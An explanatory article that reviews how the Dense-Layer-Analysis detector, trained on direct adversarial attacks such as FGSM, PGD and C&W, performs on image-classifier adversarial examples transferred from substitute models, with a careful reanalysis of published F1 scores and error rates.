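# Detecting transferred adversarial examples: how detectors trained on direct attacks perform when the perturbation was made on another model

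## What are transferred adversarial examples, and what does a detector do?

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual setting is image classification. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a ship can change the classifier's answer to "frog", even though a person still sees the same ship. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first account of adversarial examples in deep networks. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a hard-to-see perturbation that changed the answer.

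Broadly, defenders can try to make the classifier harder to fool, or they can leave it unchanged and add a detector, a second program that flags inputs that look tampered with. The detector often learns from adversarial examples, which the defender will naturally make on their own classifier. An outside attacker usually has no copy of that classifier, so they would compute the perturbation on another model and hope that it also fools the defender's. Does a detector trained on the defender's examples still catch the attacker's?

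### A definition that names one model

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to an image $x$, and $H(x)$ for the class that a person would assign. Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, start from a benign image that the classifier gets right, so that $f(x) = H(x)$, and count an altered image $x'$ as adversarial if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(x') = H(x), \qquad f(x') \ne H(x').$$

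In words: the altered image lies close to the original, the person's label stays the same, and the model's label is now wrong.

"Close" needs a measure of distance. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, the $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance over all pixels, and the $\ell_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), point out that no such metric matches human perception perfectly. In practice, researchers rely on a small $\varepsilon$ instead of showing people tens of thousands of altered pictures to find out $H(x')$.

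The definition also depends on the particular classifier $f$. The same altered image can be adversarial for one classifier and harmless to another, and an attack may fail. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warn in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification, though they call all of the output "adversarial images". Sperl and colleagues recommend keeping only the images that fool the protected classifier. The transfer rates below suggest that this filter can discard many images made on a different model.

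### Five attacks

In three of the attacks in Sperl and colleagues' experiments, the attacker fixes a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ in advance and does as much damage as possible within it. These attacks need the model's loss $J(x, y)$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss.

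**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction, once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

On MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of adversarial examples when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

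**BIM**, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time. After each step it clips the image so that no pixel strays more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left( x_n + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_n, y)) \right), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

**PGD**, projected gradient descent, has almost the same update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from random points inside the budget and rerun it many times. The runs ended at very similar loss values, and on that basis they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better. (Anyone who checks these formulas against Philip Sperl's doctoral thesis, *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis* (2023), will find a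 minus sign in place of the plus. The original papers have the plus, which is right if the aim is to raise the loss on the correct class.)

The remaining two attacks look for the smallest change that works.

**DeepFool** (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. It enlarges the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. Its perturbations were about five times smaller on average than FGSM's, and about ten times smaller on the large ImageNet photographs.

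**Carlini-Wagner**, or C&W, treats the search as one optimisation problem. In the $\ell_2$ version, which *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) sets out compactly, the attacker chooses a wrong class $t$ and minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left( \max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa \right),$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $\kappa$ is the margin by which class $t$ should win. (A change of variables keeps the pixels in their legal range.) According to Sperl, the typical setting is $\kappa = 0$, so the attack gains nothing by pushing further once the wrong class is level with its nearest rival.

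A DeepFool image lies just past the decision boundary of the particular model it was made on, and roughly the same is true of a C&W image with $\kappa = 0$. FGSM perturbs an image by the full amount allowed, even when a smaller perturbation would have fooled the model.

### From a substitute to the target

The target model is the classifier under attack. A direct example is an adversarial example that the attacker computed on the target itself. A transferred example is one that the attacker computed on a different model, the substitute, and then gave to the target.

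The transfer of adversarial examples between models was the more surprising part of the 2013 discovery. Szegedy and colleagues built two MNIST networks, one with hidden layers of 100 units and the other with hidden layers of 200, and tested each on the adversarial images made for the other. Images made for the wider network caused errors in the narrower one 20.3% of the time, compared with 6.6% in the other direction. Transfer between these two networks was weak, but it was clearly more than the effect of noise, since larger random noise caused no errors in either.

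In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) measured how often perturbations computed on one model also change a second model's answer. They trained five neural networks on separate subsets of MNIST, with 10,000 digits each, and attacked them using FGSM with a large perturbation budget of 0.3. Each network misclassified at least 49% of the images made on any other. The results varied far more across different kinds of model, such as logistic regression and decision trees. A neural network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images, depending on the kind of model they were made on.

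To mount a transfer attack, the attacker first needs a substitute for the target model. They can train one if they have labelled data for the same task, or download a ready-made model. If they can do neither, they can use the target to label training data, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They collected a few inputs (for digits, say, ten pictures of each), picked a plausible architecture and trained the substitute on the target's labels. Then they generated new inputs by slightly changing the old ones in directions that changed the substitute's output, labelled these with the target and trained the substitute again, repeating the process several times. Once the substitute is good enough, the attacker can use their full knowledge of it, including its gradients, to run FGSM or any of the other attacks on it, and then submit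 the results to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the examples, although the attackers knew nothing about its internals.

How often transferred examples succeed depends heavily on the models involved. Mądry and colleagues hardened networks by training them on PGD examples, which is called adversarial training. Transferred examples were less effective than direct attacks against these networks. The hardened MNIST model kept an accuracy of more than 95% on transferred examples, compared with 89% under the strongest direct attacks. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 64% on transferred examples and 46% under direct attacks. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that transferred examples still worked against larger ImageNet models, using a newer attack with a budget of 16 grey levels out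 of 255. The average accuracy of ordinary target models fell to 32.88% when the substitutes were also ordinary models, and to 26.58% when the substitutes had gone through adversarial training.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the target's architecture and weights to make a direct example, because all five attacks use the target's gradients. To make a transferred example, the attacker needs to know what task the target performs and what its inputs look like, and needs a way to get a substitute model. In the strict setting of Awad and colleagues, the attacker sends no queries to the target while preparing the images. In the MetaMind attack, the attackers sent queries but saw only the returned labels.

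A stronger attacker than either also knows the detector. They can treat the classifier and detector as one model and search for an image that fools the classifier without triggering the detector. Sperl and colleagues call this an adaptive attack and test it separately. The outside attacker, by contrast, computes the perturbation on a substitute model without accounting for the detector or any other defence around the target.

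The conventional names for these settings are used inconsistently. In the 2019 preprint, "white-box" means that the attacker knows the target model. In Sperl's thesis, that situation is "gray-box", and "white-box" means that the attacker also knows the defence. "Direct" and "transferred" depend only on which model the attacker used to compute the perturbation, so their meaning is the same under both conventions.

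### What a detector outputs, and what it learns from

A detector labels an input as benign or adversarial. Typically it computes a score and compares it with a threshold. The operator can lower the threshold to catch more attacks, but this also causes more false alarms. The detector does not repair the image or supply the correct class. In Sperl and colleagues' design, an alarm sends the input to a human expert.

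Some detectors examine the image, while others compare the target model's outputs on several simplified copies of it. The alarm model of Sperl and colleagues is a second neural network that takes the target's internal activations as input.

A detector that learns from labelled attacks needs a supply of them, and direct examples are easy to make because the defender has the target's gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed FGSM at 20 milliseconds per image and DeepFool at 110 for a small MNIST network on a 2015 laptop. At those speeds, a defender could make an FGSM version of all 60,000 MNIST training digits in 20 minutes, and a DeepFool version in under two hours. Transferred examples are harder to collect. The defender can train substitute models too, but has to guess which architecture, training data and attack method the attacker will choose.

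### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that a tester gives a detector 1,000 adversarial and 1,000 benign inputs, with these (invented) results:

| | Flagged as adversarial | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial input | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) |
| Benign input | 200 false positives (FP) | 800 true negatives (TN) |

*Accuracy* is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, here 1,700 of 2,000, or 0.85. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are justified, 900 of 1,100, or 0.82. *Recall* is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, 0.90, so it misses 10% of the attacks. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of benign inputs that it flags, 0.20. The *F1-score*, which Sperl and colleagues use as their main measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

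$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{1800}{1800 + 200 + 100} \approx 0.857.$$

Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of adversarial inputs in the test set, while recall and the false-alarm rate do not. If only one input in a thousand were adversarial, the same detector would raise 199,800 false alarms and 900 correct ones per million inputs, and its precision would drop to about 0.0045.

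This makes it worth knowing what a useless detector would score. Take a test set of $N$ inputs of which a fraction $p$ is adversarial, and a detector that flags everything. It catches all the attacks, so $TP = pN$ and $FN = 0$, and it flags all the benign inputs, so $FP = (1-p)N$. Its F1-score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pN}{2pN + (1-p)N} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The always-alarm score is the F1 of a detector that flags every input. On a test set that is half attacks and half benign inputs, it is 0.667, which is high for a detector that provides no information. A detector that catches half of the attacks with no false alarms also scores 0.667, as does one that catches 60% of the attacks and flags 20% of the benign inputs. An operator would treat these three detectors very differently, even though they have the same F1.

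The baseline also changes with the test set. If a tester pools five attack sets with one benign set of the same size as each, $p$ is 5/6 and the always-alarm score rises to 0.909. An F1-score of 0.90, which would be respectable on the half-and-half set, would then be slightly worse than flagging every input.

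## How is an alarm model built?

Sperl and colleagues based their detector, Dense-Layer-Analysis (DLA), on an idea from software testing. Programmers check how much of a program's code their tests have run, and researchers who test neural networks had started counting how many neurons an input activates. Sperl and colleagues suspected that an adversarial image activates an unusual combination of neurons, and that a second network could learn to recognise it. They still use the testers' term "neuron coverage", although DLA uses the neurons' values rather than a count.

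DLA uses only the dense layers. In a dense layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and usually replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. In an image classifier, the dense layers typically come last, after convolutional layers that detect local patterns such as edges.

### One image through the pipeline

Suppose the target is KerasExC, a small CIFAR-10 network based on an example from the Keras library, and one of its training images is the ship from the beginning.

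The defender runs FGSM on the ship and keeps the altered picture only if the target misclassifies it, for example as a frog. They do the same for images of every class. Sperl and colleagues recommend spreading the wrong answers evenly over the other nine classes, so that the altered ships used to train the alarm model aren't all classified as frogs.

Next, the defender runs the original ship and the altered ship through the target and records what happens inside. Each picture goes in as 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. KerasExC has a dense layer of 512 units followed by an output layer of ten, one for each class, so each picture produces a row of 522 activations. In general, for a target with $L$ dense layers, the row is

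$$a(x) = \left[\, a^{(1)}(x),\; a^{(2)}(x),\; \dots,\; a^{(L)}(x) \,\right],$$

where $a^{(l)}(x)$ lists the activations of dense layer $l$ for the image $x$. The defender labels the first row "benign" and the second "adversarial". At this stage they ignore the class that the target predicted.

After doing this for the whole training set, the defender has a table of labelled rows and trains the alarm model on it as an ordinary two-class classifier. (The pseudocode in the preprint has two lines crossed, so that the adversarial images' activations end up in the benign set and the other way round. The accompanying text has it right.)

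When someone submits a picture, the target classifies it as usual, and the alarm model takes the 522 activations from that same run as input. If it classifies them as adversarial, the system raises an alarm. The alarm model doesn't receive the pixels or an unaltered original for comparison. DLA doesn't change the target's weights, so the target remains as accurate as before.

Sperl and colleagues recommend training a separate alarm model for each attack method. An operator with five alarm models has to decide whether to flag an input when any one of them raises an alarm, when a majority do, or only when all five do. The experiments below, however, use a single alarm model to classify each input.

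An alarm model only works with the target it was trained for. Unit 37 of one network does not correspond to unit 37 of another, and even retraining the same architecture from scratch would change what each column represents.

### The alarm network and its four targets

The alarm model is a small network with five hidden dense layers of 112, 100, 300, 200 and 77 units. Its output layer has two units, whose values are probabilities that add up to 1. The higher probability determines the model's answer, so the operator has no threshold to set. With 522 inputs, the network has about 176,000 adjustable weights.

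Sperl and colleagues trained every alarm model for ten epochs (passes over the training data) in batches of 100. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 benign images and about as many adversarial ones, that is roughly 10,000 updates. They used the same network and settings for every target and attack to show that DLA works without tuning. They acknowledge that some of the alarm models underfitted as a result, meaning the models hadn't fully learned even their own training data.

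The four main targets are also small by any recent standard:

| Target | Data | Architecture | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | two convolutional layers, then dense layers | 0.976 | 0.987 |
| KerasExM | MNIST | one hidden dense layer of 512 units | 0.972 | 0.985 |
| KerasExC | CIFAR-10 | four convolutional layers, then a dense layer of 512 units | 0.888 | 0.889 |
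| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | three blocks of convolutional layers, then average pooling | 1.000 | 0.840 |

These figures are from 2019. In his thesis, Sperl gives both CIFAR-10 targets a test accuracy of only 79.0%, but the alarm models' scores on their own attacks match the preprint's to two decimals. His table also describes KerasExM differently, as a convolutional network whose only dense layer is the output. This would matter a good deal for DLA, because the alarm model would receive 10 activations per digit instead of 522. In the text, however, he still calls KerasExM a multi-layer perceptron, which fits the older description.

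It is similarly unclear how much of ResNet the alarm model had access to. A standard ResNet for CIFAR-10 has only one dense layer, the ten-unit output, so an alarm model that reads only dense layers should get ten numbers. Yet Sperl attributes ResNet's weak protection against adaptive attacks partly to its large feature space, which seems inconsistent with an input of ten numbers.

Sperl and colleagues kept the usual split of each dataset to avoid testing on images used in training. They trained the alarm models on adversarial examples made from the training images (60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10) and tested them on adversarial examples made from the 10,000 test images.

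In the transfer attacks, each dataset had two models, and each model served as the substitute when the other was the target. The pairs were LeNet and KerasExM on MNIST, and KerasExC and ResNet on CIFAR-10. Each target was therefore tested on transferred examples from only one substitute. The models in each pair are also quite dissimilar. On MNIST, LeNet is convolutional and KerasExM is a plain dense network, if the older description of it is correct. On CIFAR-10, KerasExC is shallow and ResNet is much deeper.

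### How well does an alarm model detect its own attack?

The simplest test uses direct examples from the same attack method that the alarm model was trained on. Sperl and colleagues report these F1-scores:

| Target | FGSM | C&W | DeepFool | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| KerasExM (MNIST) | 0.992 | 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| KerasExC (CIFAR-10) | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.852 |
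| ResNet (CIFAR-10) | 0.815 | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.832 |

The alarm models score from 0.975 to 0.993 on MNIST, which is close to perfect, and from 0.727 to 0.855 on CIFAR-10. The test sets are roughly half benign and half adversarial, so a detector that always raised an alarm would score about 0.667. The C&W alarm models on CIFAR-10 beat that score, but not by much.

The preprint also reports the error rates behind these scores. On average, the MNIST alarm models flagged 2% of benign images and missed 1% of attacks, while the CIFAR-10 models flagged 22% and missed 16%. The worst case was C&W on ResNet, where the alarm model flagged 37% of benign images and missed 22% of attacks. That false alarm rate would hardly be practical for an operator with mostly honest users, since more than a third of ordinary pictures would go to a human expert.

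In his thesis, Sperl reports the errors the other way round, with the CIFAR-10 models flagging 14% of benign images on average and missing 21% of attacks. In 2019, he and his colleagues recommended DLA for security-sensitive uses because it erred towards false alarms, but in the thesis he advises adapting it first because it misses too many attacks.

The arithmetic favours the preprint. Take C&W on ResNet again, with equal numbers of benign and adversarial images. A recall of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.37, as in the preprint, give

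$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.78}{2 \times 0.78 + 0.37 + 0.22} \approx 0.73,$$

which matches the published score. The thesis has a recall of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 0.26, and these give 0.70. Moreover, the preprint's numbers imply a precision of 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.37) = 0.68, which is exactly the thesis's "recall". The same thing happens with the other CIFAR-10 entries, to within rounding. Most likely the true labels and the predicted labels changed places somewhere in the thesis's calculation.

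DLA itself probably accounts for less of the weakness on CIFAR-10 than these scores suggest. Later in the thesis, Sperl ran DLA again as a baseline for a newer detector. He trained new versions of the targets, which had test accuracies of 85.0% and 91.8% on CIFAR-10. He also gave DLA a smaller alarm model, trained for 50 epochs, with a single output that allows a threshold. This time he measured the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen benign one. On CIFAR-10, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00, including on C&W.

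An AUC and an F1-score are not directly comparable, but if the alarm scores of benign and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 would let an operator catch roughly 91% of attacks while flagging roughly 9% of benign images. That would be far better than the 2019 results. Sperl changed several things at once, so one can't tell which of them helped, but underfitting is an obvious possible reason the 2019 alarm models did worse. None of the later experiments used transferred examples, so the evidence on transfer still comes from the older alarm models.

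ResNet's many false alarms may have a more specific cause. It classified its training images perfectly but got 16% of the test images wrong. An alarm model that learned what "benign" looks like from images that ResNet had memorised could well find ordinary new images suspicious. KerasExC was equally accurate on both sets, and its alarm models flagged 18% of benign images on average, compared with 26% for ResNet. (C&W accounts for a fair part of that difference.)

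### Is it just detecting noise?

Every benign image in the test is clean, and every adversarial image is a clean image with a perturbation added. The alarm model may be detecting only that something has been added, so we can't tell from a high score what it has learned.

Sperl and colleagues checked this by adding noise to benign images. For each attack, they added enough noise to change the benign images as much as the attack had changed its own, using that attack's distance measure. The noisy images kept their meaning and the target still classified them correctly, so an alarm on one of them is a false alarm.

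On LeNet, the F1-score fell from 0.988 to 0.896 for FGSM and from 0.977 to 0.913 for C&W. On ResNet with FGSM, it fell from 0.815 to 0.791. Sperl and colleagues conclude that DLA is robust to noise, since the scores drop by at most 10%.

That is a generous way to put it. The FGSM alarm model on LeNet caught practically every attack, and when a detector misses nothing, the F1-score fixes the number of false alarms per attack:

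$$\frac{FP}{TP} = 2\left(\frac{1}{F_1} - 1\right).$$

A score of 0.988 means about 2 false alarms for every 100 attacks, and 0.896 means about 23. If the alarm model still caught every attack in the noise test, its false alarms rose roughly tenfold. Sperl is more careful in the thesis, writing that noise "noticeably reduced the performance of the system".

Still, the LeNet alarm model must be using something besides noise. A pure noise detector would flag every noisy image. If half of the benign images were noisy, it would raise 50 false alarms per 100 attacks and score 0.80, well below LeNet's 0.896. ResNet's score of 0.791 wouldn't rule out a pure noise detector by itself, but the small drop suggests that noise had little effect on the ResNet alarm model.

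Testing images whose adversarial perturbation fails to fool the target would have been more informative for transferred examples. Unlike random noise, which has no particular direction, such a perturbation is built to push the image towards another class, but the target still classifies the image correctly. DLA discards these images at the second step, so neither control shows how an alarm model reacts to them.

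### Is it just detecting wrong answers?

The alarm model might also be detecting mistakes in general rather than attacks. Every adversarial example that passes the filter makes the target answer wrongly, while most benign images get a correct answer. If wrong answers produce a distinctive pattern in the dense layers, the alarm model could learn that pattern without learning anything specific to attacks.

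To test this, Sperl and colleagues took unaltered images that the target misclassified, labeled their activations as if they came from attacks, and tried to train an alarm model to detect them, but could not. They take this as support for the main hypothesis. In their view, a target's activations are much the same whether it classifies a benign image correctly or not, and only an adversarial example produces the distinctive pattern.

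This is a sensible test, but the failure is weak evidence. For one thing, the alarm model had very little to learn from. LeNet's training accuracy of 0.976 leaves 1,440 misclassified images among 60,000, compared with some 60,000 adversarial examples in the main experiment. With so few positives, a network can reach an accuracy of 97.6% by never raising an alarm, and networks trained for a short time often settle for just that. KerasExC supplies about 5,600 mistakes. ResNet is the extreme case: a training accuracy of 1.000, even allowing for rounding, leaves at most 25 mistakes out of 50,000. (With the thesis's figure of 96.1%, there would be about 1,950.)

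It's also a bit surprising that the alarm model detected nothing. Neural networks tend to be less confident about images they get wrong, and the target's output layer is part of the alarm model's input, so one would expect it to do somewhat better than chance on that alone. Sperl and colleagues give no scores for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the alarm models were useless or merely poor. A fairer test would balance the two classes, or take the mistakes from images the target hadn't trained on.

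### Does the pattern stay the same whatever the attack?

The weak version of the hypothesis is that adversarial examples leave some trace in the dense layers that a network can learn to recognise. The own-attack scores support this well on MNIST and moderately on CIFAR-10, and the noise control adds some support. The strong version is that every attack method leaves the same trace, so an alarm model trained on one attack would also catch attacks that nobody has invented yet. Sperl and colleagues claim this in the abstract of the 2020 conference paper, writing that their experiments point to detection of "future, yet unknown, attacks".

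Sperl and colleagues' own tests across attacks gave mixed results. For FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, it hardly matters which of the four the alarm model was trained on. F1-scores for all sixteen combinations of training and test attack were between 0.840 and 0.855 on KerasExC, and between 0.815 and 0.835 on ResNet. This might be expected for FGSM, BIM and PGD, which all follow the sign of the same gradient. The result for DeepFool is more impressive, because DeepFool searches for the smallest change that fools the model, yet an alarm model trained on FGSM detects it almost as well as one trained on DeepFool.

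C&W breaks the pattern. These are the scores on direct C&W examples:

| Target | Alarm model trained on C&W | Alarm models trained on one of the other four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.977 | 0.615 to 0.843 |
| KerasExM | 0.975 | 0.641 to 0.850 |
| KerasExC | 0.733 | 0.414 to 0.470 |
| ResNet | 0.727 | 0.434 to 0.469 |

On CIFAR-10, alarm models trained on FGSM, BIM, PGD or DeepFool mostly failed to detect C&W, a "yet unknown" attack for them, and scored well below what always raising the alarm would score. Sperl and colleagues read this as a sign of how powerful C&W is. They may be right, but the result is also a counterexample to the strong version of their hypothesis.

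Sperl and colleagues recommend training one alarm model per attack because, they say, the methods influence the activation patterns "distinctively". This is in tension with the idea that all attacks leave the same trace, since one alarm model would then be enough.

DeClaW, a later detector introduced in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning of Outlier Adversarial Examples*, shows the differences between attacks more clearly. It also feeds information from the target's hidden layers into a second network, condensed into 176 features. On CIFAR-10 it recognised 96% of adversarial examples from eleven attack methods and 93% of clean images. After its developers had grouped similar attacks, it could also identify an example's group with 93.5% accuracy. So hidden activations can contain a good deal of information about the attack method. The attacks may still leave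 a shared trace, but training an alarm model on a single attack does nothing to favour that trace over the one peculiar to the attack.

In his thesis, Sperl makes a narrower claim, that DLA should detect unknown attacks if they "follow similar approaches as current ones". This fits the data better but leaves open what counts as similar. A transferred FGSM example is made with the same formula as a direct one, and possibly the same budget, and only the model that supplied the gradient differs. Even so, most of the single-attack alarm models score lower on transferred examples than on the attack they were trained on.

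## How much lower do alarm models score on transferred examples?

On average the F1-score drops by 0.12 to 0.30, depending on the target. Sperl and colleagues gave each single-attack alarm model (one trained on direct examples from one attack method) a test set of benign images and transferred examples. Five training attacks and four targets make twenty scores:

| Alarm model trained on | LeNet (MNIST) | KerasExM (MNIST) | KerasExC (CIFAR-10) | ResNet (CIFAR-10) |
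|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.839 | 0.792 | 0.578 | 0.674 |
| BIM | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.530 | 0.658 |
| PGD | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.543 | 0.651 |
| DeepFool | 0.857 | 0.871 | 0.540 | 0.686 |
| C&W | 0.905 | 0.933 | 0.449 | 0.753 |
| *Mean on transferred examples* | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.528 | 0.685 |
| *Mean on own attack* | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.826 | 0.808 |

Nineteen of the twenty alarm models score lower on transferred examples than on direct examples of the attack they were trained on. The exception is the C&W alarm model on ResNet, which scores 0.753 on transferred examples and 0.727 on direct C&W examples. KerasExC has the largest drop. If half of its test images were adversarial, flagging every image would score 0.667, which is higher than the scores of all five of its alarm models.

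### Ruling out the test set

Many transferred images don't fool the target, and discarding them lowers the adversarial share of the test set and with it the F1-score. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 transferred images fool the target and the tester keeps all 10,000 benign images. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 would then have an F1-score of 0.62, compared with 0.857 on a test set that is half adversarial.

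So the F1-scores alone can't show that the alarm models got worse. But Sperl and colleagues also give the accuracy for each test, and accuracy is a weighted average of two rates:

$$\text{accuracy} = p \cdot \text{recall} + (1-p)(1 - \text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $p$ is the adversarial share. If an alarm model treated transferred examples exactly like the direct examples it was trained on, both rates would stay the same, and its accuracy would have to lie somewhere between them, whatever the value of $p$.

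When tested on its own attack, the FGSM alarm model on LeNet caught practically every adversarial image and passed 98% of the benign ones. If it did as well on the transferred set, its accuracy would be at least about 0.98 for any mix of benign and adversarial images, but it is 0.924. The benign images presumably come from the same 10,000 as before, so the model must be missing more attacks.

The same reasoning works for nineteen of the twenty alarm models. The exception is the C&W model on ResNet, which caught 78% of its own attacks and passed 63% of benign images. Its accuracy on the transferred set was 0.703, between those two rates, so it may have performed much as before. A larger share of adversarial images in the transferred set could explain its higher F1-score, but would also have raised its accuracy slightly. Its accuracy instead fell from 0.707, so the error rates probably changed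 a little too.

### The choice of training attack

All the alarm models for one target were presumably tested on the same transferred set, so the scores within a column are easier to compare, and they differ a lot. On LeNet, the PGD alarm model scores 0.760 and the C&W model 0.905. The gap between the best and worst alarm model is 0.10 to 0.16 on every target. On the two MNIST targets, that is about as large as the average drop in score from direct to transferred examples.

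The order is also the same on LeNet, KerasExM and ResNet, with C&W first, followed by DeepFool, FGSM, BIM and PGD, except that FGSM and BIM tie on KerasExM. C&W and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and they may produce better training examples than attacks that use up a fixed perturbation budget.

The order may have a simpler explanation, though, because it closely follows how often each alarm model flags benign images. On ResNet, the false-alarm rate is 37% for the C&W alarm model, 25% for DeepFool, 24% for FGSM and BIM, and 22% for PGD. On LeNet, the rates are 3% for C&W, 2% for DeepFool and FGSM, and 1% for BIM and PGD. KerasExM shows the same pattern. An alarm model that flags more images overall will tend to catch more transferred examples too, even if it is no better at telling them apart from benign images.

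Comparing the recall of all five alarm models at the same false-alarm rate would separate the two explanations. Sperl and colleagues could not do this directly because their alarm models have no adjustable threshold. So we know that the C&W alarm model catches more on three targets, but we don't know whether a defender should train on C&W examples.

For four of the five C&W alarm models, the score on transferred examples rises with the false-alarm rate. This pattern can't be assumed, though, because KerasExC's model has the highest false-alarm rate, at 24%, and the lowest score, 0.449.

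The direct attacks give a hint of what went wrong:

| Target | C&W alarm model on direct C&W | On the other four direct attacks | On transferred examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.977 | 0.933 to 0.957 | 0.905 |
| KerasExM | 0.975 | 0.960 to 0.973 | 0.933 |
| KerasExC | 0.733 | 0.625 to 0.679 | 0.449 |
| ResNet | 0.727 | 0.713 to 0.716 | 0.753 |

On three targets, the C&W alarm model scores only slightly lower on other direct attacks. On KerasExC its score drops more, so what it learned there seems fairly specific to C&W. A defender could have noticed this without any transferred examples, by testing the alarm model on direct examples from the other attacks. Four targets are too few to establish this as a rule, but the check is easy to run.

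### Some direct attacks are harder

If the alarm models had trouble only with transferred examples, they should do well on every direct attack, including ones they weren't trained on. The full set of cross-tests for LeNet shows that they don't:

| Trained on | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | C&W | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.945 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.920 | 0.655 | 0.772 |
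| PGD | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.921 | 0.615 | 0.760 |
| DeepFool | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| C&W | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.933 | 0.977 | 0.905 |

An alarm model trained on FGSM, BIM or PGD detects the other two attacks almost as well as alarm models trained on them do. The score drops by at most about 0.002 on average across all four targets. DeepFool is a little harder to detect for MNIST alarm models that weren't trained on it. The largest drop is on KerasExM, where the alarm model trained on PGD scores 0.865 on DeepFool, compared with 0.982 for the one trained on DeepFool.

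Direct C&W examples are harder than transferred ones. For a fair comparison, the C&W alarm model has to be left out, since it was trained on C&W. These are the mean scores of the other four alarm models:

| Target | Own attack | Transferred examples | Direct C&W examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| KerasExM | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| KerasExC | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| ResNet | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

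The difference looks smaller in the averages that Sperl and colleagues report. The mean for C&W is 0.770 on LeNet and 0.500 on KerasExC, but these means include the alarm model trained on C&W, which raises them. The mean for transferred examples isn't raised in this way, because none of the five alarm models was trained on them.

Each of the sixteen alarm models has a higher accuracy and a higher F1-score on the transferred set. A different proportion of adversarial images cannot explain this. When an alarm model misses many attacks and rarely flags benign images, a larger adversarial share raises its F1-score but lowers its accuracy. Both scores can be higher on the transferred set only if the alarm model catches a larger share of the attacks in it.

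Transfer lowers the alarm model's score, but an unfamiliar attack method can lower it more. An attacker with full access who runs C&W directly on the target can therefore be harder to detect than one who has to craft examples on another model. Sperl and colleagues saw an early sign of this in a two-dimensional plot of LeNet's dense-layer activations, where benign and adversarial points overlapped more for C&W than for the other attacks.

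The alarm models' weaknesses on C&W and on transferred examples also seem to be related. The alarm models on LeNet, KerasExM and ResNet rank in the same order on both. Both kinds of example may leave a faint version of a trace that the alarm models have learned to detect, or the order may again only reflect how easily each alarm model goes off. The ranking alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

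### The claim about unknown attacks

Sperl and colleagues use these cross-tests to argue that DLA can most likely detect unknown attacks. They average each alarm model's scores over all the attacks, and each attack's scores over the alarm models.

These averages include the attack that the alarm model was trained on and others like it. The PGD alarm model on LeNet has a mean of 0.878 over six test sets. It scores 0.989 to 0.991 on PGD and the closely related FGSM and BIM. Its mean on the other three (DeepFool, C&W and transferred examples) is 0.765, which is a much better guide to its performance on unknown attacks.

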